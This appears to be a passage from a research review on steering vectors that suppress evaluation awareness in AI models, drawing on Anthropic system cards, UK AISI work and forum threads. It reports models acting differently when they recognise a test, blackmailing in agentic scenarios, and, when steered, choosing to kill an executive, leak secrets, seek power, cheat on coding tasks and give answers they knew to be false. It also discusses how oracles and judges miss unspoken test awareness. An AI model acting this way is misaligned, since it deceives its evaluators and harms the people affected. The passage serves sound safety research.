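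If misbehaviour doesn't rise under steering, as with Opus 4.5, the result is reassuring mostly on the assumption that steering stopped the model from recognising the test. Otherwise, the model may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. If misbehaviour does rise, as with Sonnet 4.5, the main concern is that the vector may have caused it in some way other than by suppressing that recognition. A vector's effects can also cancel out, for instance if it stops the model from recognising the test but also makes it more cautious.

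### Whether the model still recognises the test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading what the model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge model scores each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). The study covers six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters and uses the same 16 contrast pairs as Hua and colleagues.

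A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, planted false labels in some of the tasks it gave GPT-5. According to METR, as quoted in Ivanov's thread, GPT-5 refused more often when the task was labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or when refusal was labelled as the desired behaviour, but its final answers rarely mentioned this influence. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models surveyed almost never mentioned a test in agentic misalignment scenarios, which include blackmail. For such models, a drop in how often they mention a test is a poor measure of whether steering has worked.

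Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle detected very high rates of this awareness in the blackmail scenario without steering. The most effective steering vector reduced them substantially, but "the absolute rates remained fairly high", according to the system card as quoted in Ivanov's thread. Since Opus 4.6 apparently still recognised many of these scenarios as tests, the limited effect of steering on blackmail is weak evidence about how the model would behave in real use.

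The oracle may overestimate this awareness. One participant in the thread points out that the steered activations might represent only a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, from which the oracle could infer that the scenario is a test. A judge that reads only the text could make the opposite error, because a vector may suppress the tendency to say "this is a test" without removing the recognition, and the judge would count that as success.

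Hua argues that developers should steer at more layers until the model stops saying it is being tested, which would make him somewhat more confident that unspoken awareness had fallen too. Another researcher objects that the same vector could also suppress other things, including the model's willingness to say something controversial or to describe what influenced its decision. Steering until the model stops mentioning tests might then hide evaluation awareness that still influences it. Hua answers that spoken and unspoken awareness should fall together if the vector comes from prompts that describe a test or a real situation, rather than from examples of a model saying it is in a test. His type-hint experiment supports this because it measured behaviour instead of remarks.

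The best way to hide a test may also depend on model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models recognise tests mainly from the format of the prompt and a few telling tokens. As models approach 12 billion parameters, they rely more on reasoning about the situation and on memorised benchmarks. Steering against evaluation awareness failed in the smaller models, which may have no general representation of being in a test for a vector to suppress. Editing the prompt became less effective in the larger models. The researchers therefore combine the two methods, and describe the result as only moderately efficient. In the Gemma 3 experiment with false facts, by contrast, steering worked on the smaller models and failed on the larger ones.

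Steering could itself make a model suspicious. A participant in Ivanov's thread recalls Golden Gate Claude remarking that something seemed wrong, and worries that a vector meant to hide a test could alert the model. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude models rarely reported anything unusual unless the prompt raised the possibility. This probably isn't a large problem for the models he tested, although his results wouldn't show suspicion that a model didn't report.

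### Unrelated vectors that change blackmail rates

In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether a steering vector changes only evaluation awareness. The team repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so the details are less certain than in a first-hand account.

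The team steered all layers at once with vectors for evaluation and deployment, including one based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. It did the same with control vectors built from unrelated pairs of sentences. One control, which contrasted placing a book on the top shelf with placing it on the bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector based on Hua and colleagues' prompts.

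The direction of the control also mattered. GLM-5 usually blackmailed someone when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf, it often said it was in an evaluation and didn't blackmail anyone. The team also checked the model's mathematics and tool use to make sure that steering hadn't badly damaged its abilities. A general loss of ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, and it wouldn't explain why the two directions had opposite effects.

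The shelf vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test, so some of its effect on blackmail may have come through evaluation awareness. If so, its large effect wouldn't prove that the purpose-made vectors work through something else. But the vector would still be a poor control, because researchers use controls to estimate what steering does when it doesn't change evaluation awareness.

Smith also reports that the effects didn't always rise steadily with steering strength. One vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and make it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention a test. Such a vector could make a model look safe by suppressing the bad behaviour along with the remarks about tests.

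By contrast, controls had much smaller effects than the testing vector in Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6, and almost no effect on average in Raj's work on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The difference may come from the test as much as from the model. The GLM-5 experiment used one dramatic scenario, in which a slight disturbance early on could change the outcome. An audit covers many situations, so a control that makes the model worse in some and better in others would have little effect on the average.

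More controls would make either kind of result easier to interpret. If a purpose-made vector were no different from 20 unrelated vectors of the same length, it would have the largest effect only one time in 21. A participant in Ivanov's thread also suggests choosing controls that reduce the model's performance as much as the purpose-made vector does, to separate the effect of hiding the test from that of making the model less capable. Another doubts that this would be enough, because serious misbehaviour may require the abilities that steering damages.

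### Steering towards an automated grader

Another experiment from 2026 shows how much a vector about testing can change besides a model's belief that it is being tested. The researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a vector from 270 contrast pairs. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that a script would check its answer, and in the other, that a person would evaluate it. The model could expect grading either way, so only the type of grading differed. They added the vector at one layer for every token.

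Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to kill an executive in one scenario and to leak company secrets in another, but slightly improved its behaviour in the blackmail scenario. In text adventure games, the steered model sought more power and did more physical harm, but deceived and manipulated other characters less. In 15 of 100 attempts at coding tasks, it tried to cheat by looking up the project's later history, compared with 11 without steering and 6 when steered towards a human grader.

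Some of these changes could be reasonable guesses about what a script would reward. On TruthfulQA, for example, the steered model gave some answers it knew to be false, after reasoning that trivia tests often treat common misconceptions as correct. But it is hard to see why a script would reward killing someone. The researchers suggest that training has given the model different personas for different settings, and that the vector brings out a more ruthless one. A commenter suggests instead that the model treats every scenario as a game because a script implies no real stakes. If so, believing it was in a certain kind of test made Qwen behave worse, whereas recognising a test seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better.

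The original prompts varied two things at once, because they contrasted a script that checks for the correct answer with a person who judges overall quality. Another commenter separated the two with four kinds of prompt, pairing a machine (M) or human (H) evaluator with a criterion of correctness (C) or quality (Q):

evaluator direction = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion direction = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2

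The two directions add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. The commenter removed the overlap between them and steered with each separately, and also with a random vector of the same length as the original contrast. The table shows the results of steering away from and towards the automated grader, or the matching side of each direction. The first two result columns give the share of runs in which the model killed or leaked. The last column gives the reward-hacking gap, which is larger when the model satisfies a stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

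| Vector | Killing (−0.3 / +0.3) | Leaking (−0.3 / +0.3) | Reward-hacking gap (−0.3 / +0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.92 | 5 / 32 |
| Evaluator only | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 8 / 30 |
| Criterion only | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 17 / 14 |

The contrast between machine and human evaluators accounts for most of the vector's effect on reward hacking, the criterion accounts for most of its effect on leaking, and both contribute to killing. The evaluator direction also raised the model's power-seeking score on a personality test from 19 to 42 out of 100, while the criterion direction lowered it to 13.

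The random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 points in the opposite direction for the original vector. It changed the reward-hacking gap by only 3 points, compared with 27 for the original. This fits the GLM-5 result, since a vector with no meaning can greatly change the outcome of a single dramatic scenario while barely affecting a set of varied tasks. The commenter used only one random vector and described the work as rushed, so these figures are preliminary.

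The vector's name also describes its content poorly. Its cosine similarity was 0.54 with a general contrast between machines and humans that involved no grading, but only 0.27 with a contrast between benchmarks and the real world. The original researchers tested another vector, which contrasted a human grader with no mention of grading. Steering away from the human grader did not increase misbehaviour in the agentic misalignment scenarios, so they attribute the original effect mainly to the presence of an automated grader rather than the absence of a human one.

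### From a steered test to real use

Even a vector that removed only evaluation awareness might not show how a model behaves in deployment. Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the rise in misuse by Opus 4.6. The model may help with harmful requests more often in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would make the same check in deployment. A real criminal might also tell an implausible story, and detecting this could lead the model to refuse. In that case, steering would remove a protection that works in real use, and the steered test would make the model look less safe than it is.

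Anthropic therefore compares the steered rates with those for earlier models and with the effects of controls, rather than presenting them as forecasts of behaviour in deployment. According to Smith, UK AISI's team believes Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal models adjusting their behaviour to tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on steering for a safety claim. A participant in Ivanov's thread complains that Anthropic acknowledges the problem but still runs many of its tests without steering, including one on sabotage of its own code that it describes as sensitive to evaluation awareness.

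Researchers are also trying to make vectors more precise. A commenter replying to Hua proposes starting from real user requests and turning each into a very similar artificial test, so that the two texts in a pair differ in little besides whether they are tests. Hua thinks this is worth trying but guesses that current open models can't detect such subtle differences. UK AISI's team tried vectors that change what the model takes the test to be for, such as measuring its capability instead of its safety, and the early results were at least as good as those from hiding the test.

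Other approaches change the test instead of the model's activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared even in capable models when the system prompt no longer told them to reflect on their own thinking. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments and used it to check whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. A more realistic test avoids uncertainty about what else a steering vector has changed, but it works only if the model can't tell the simulation from real use.
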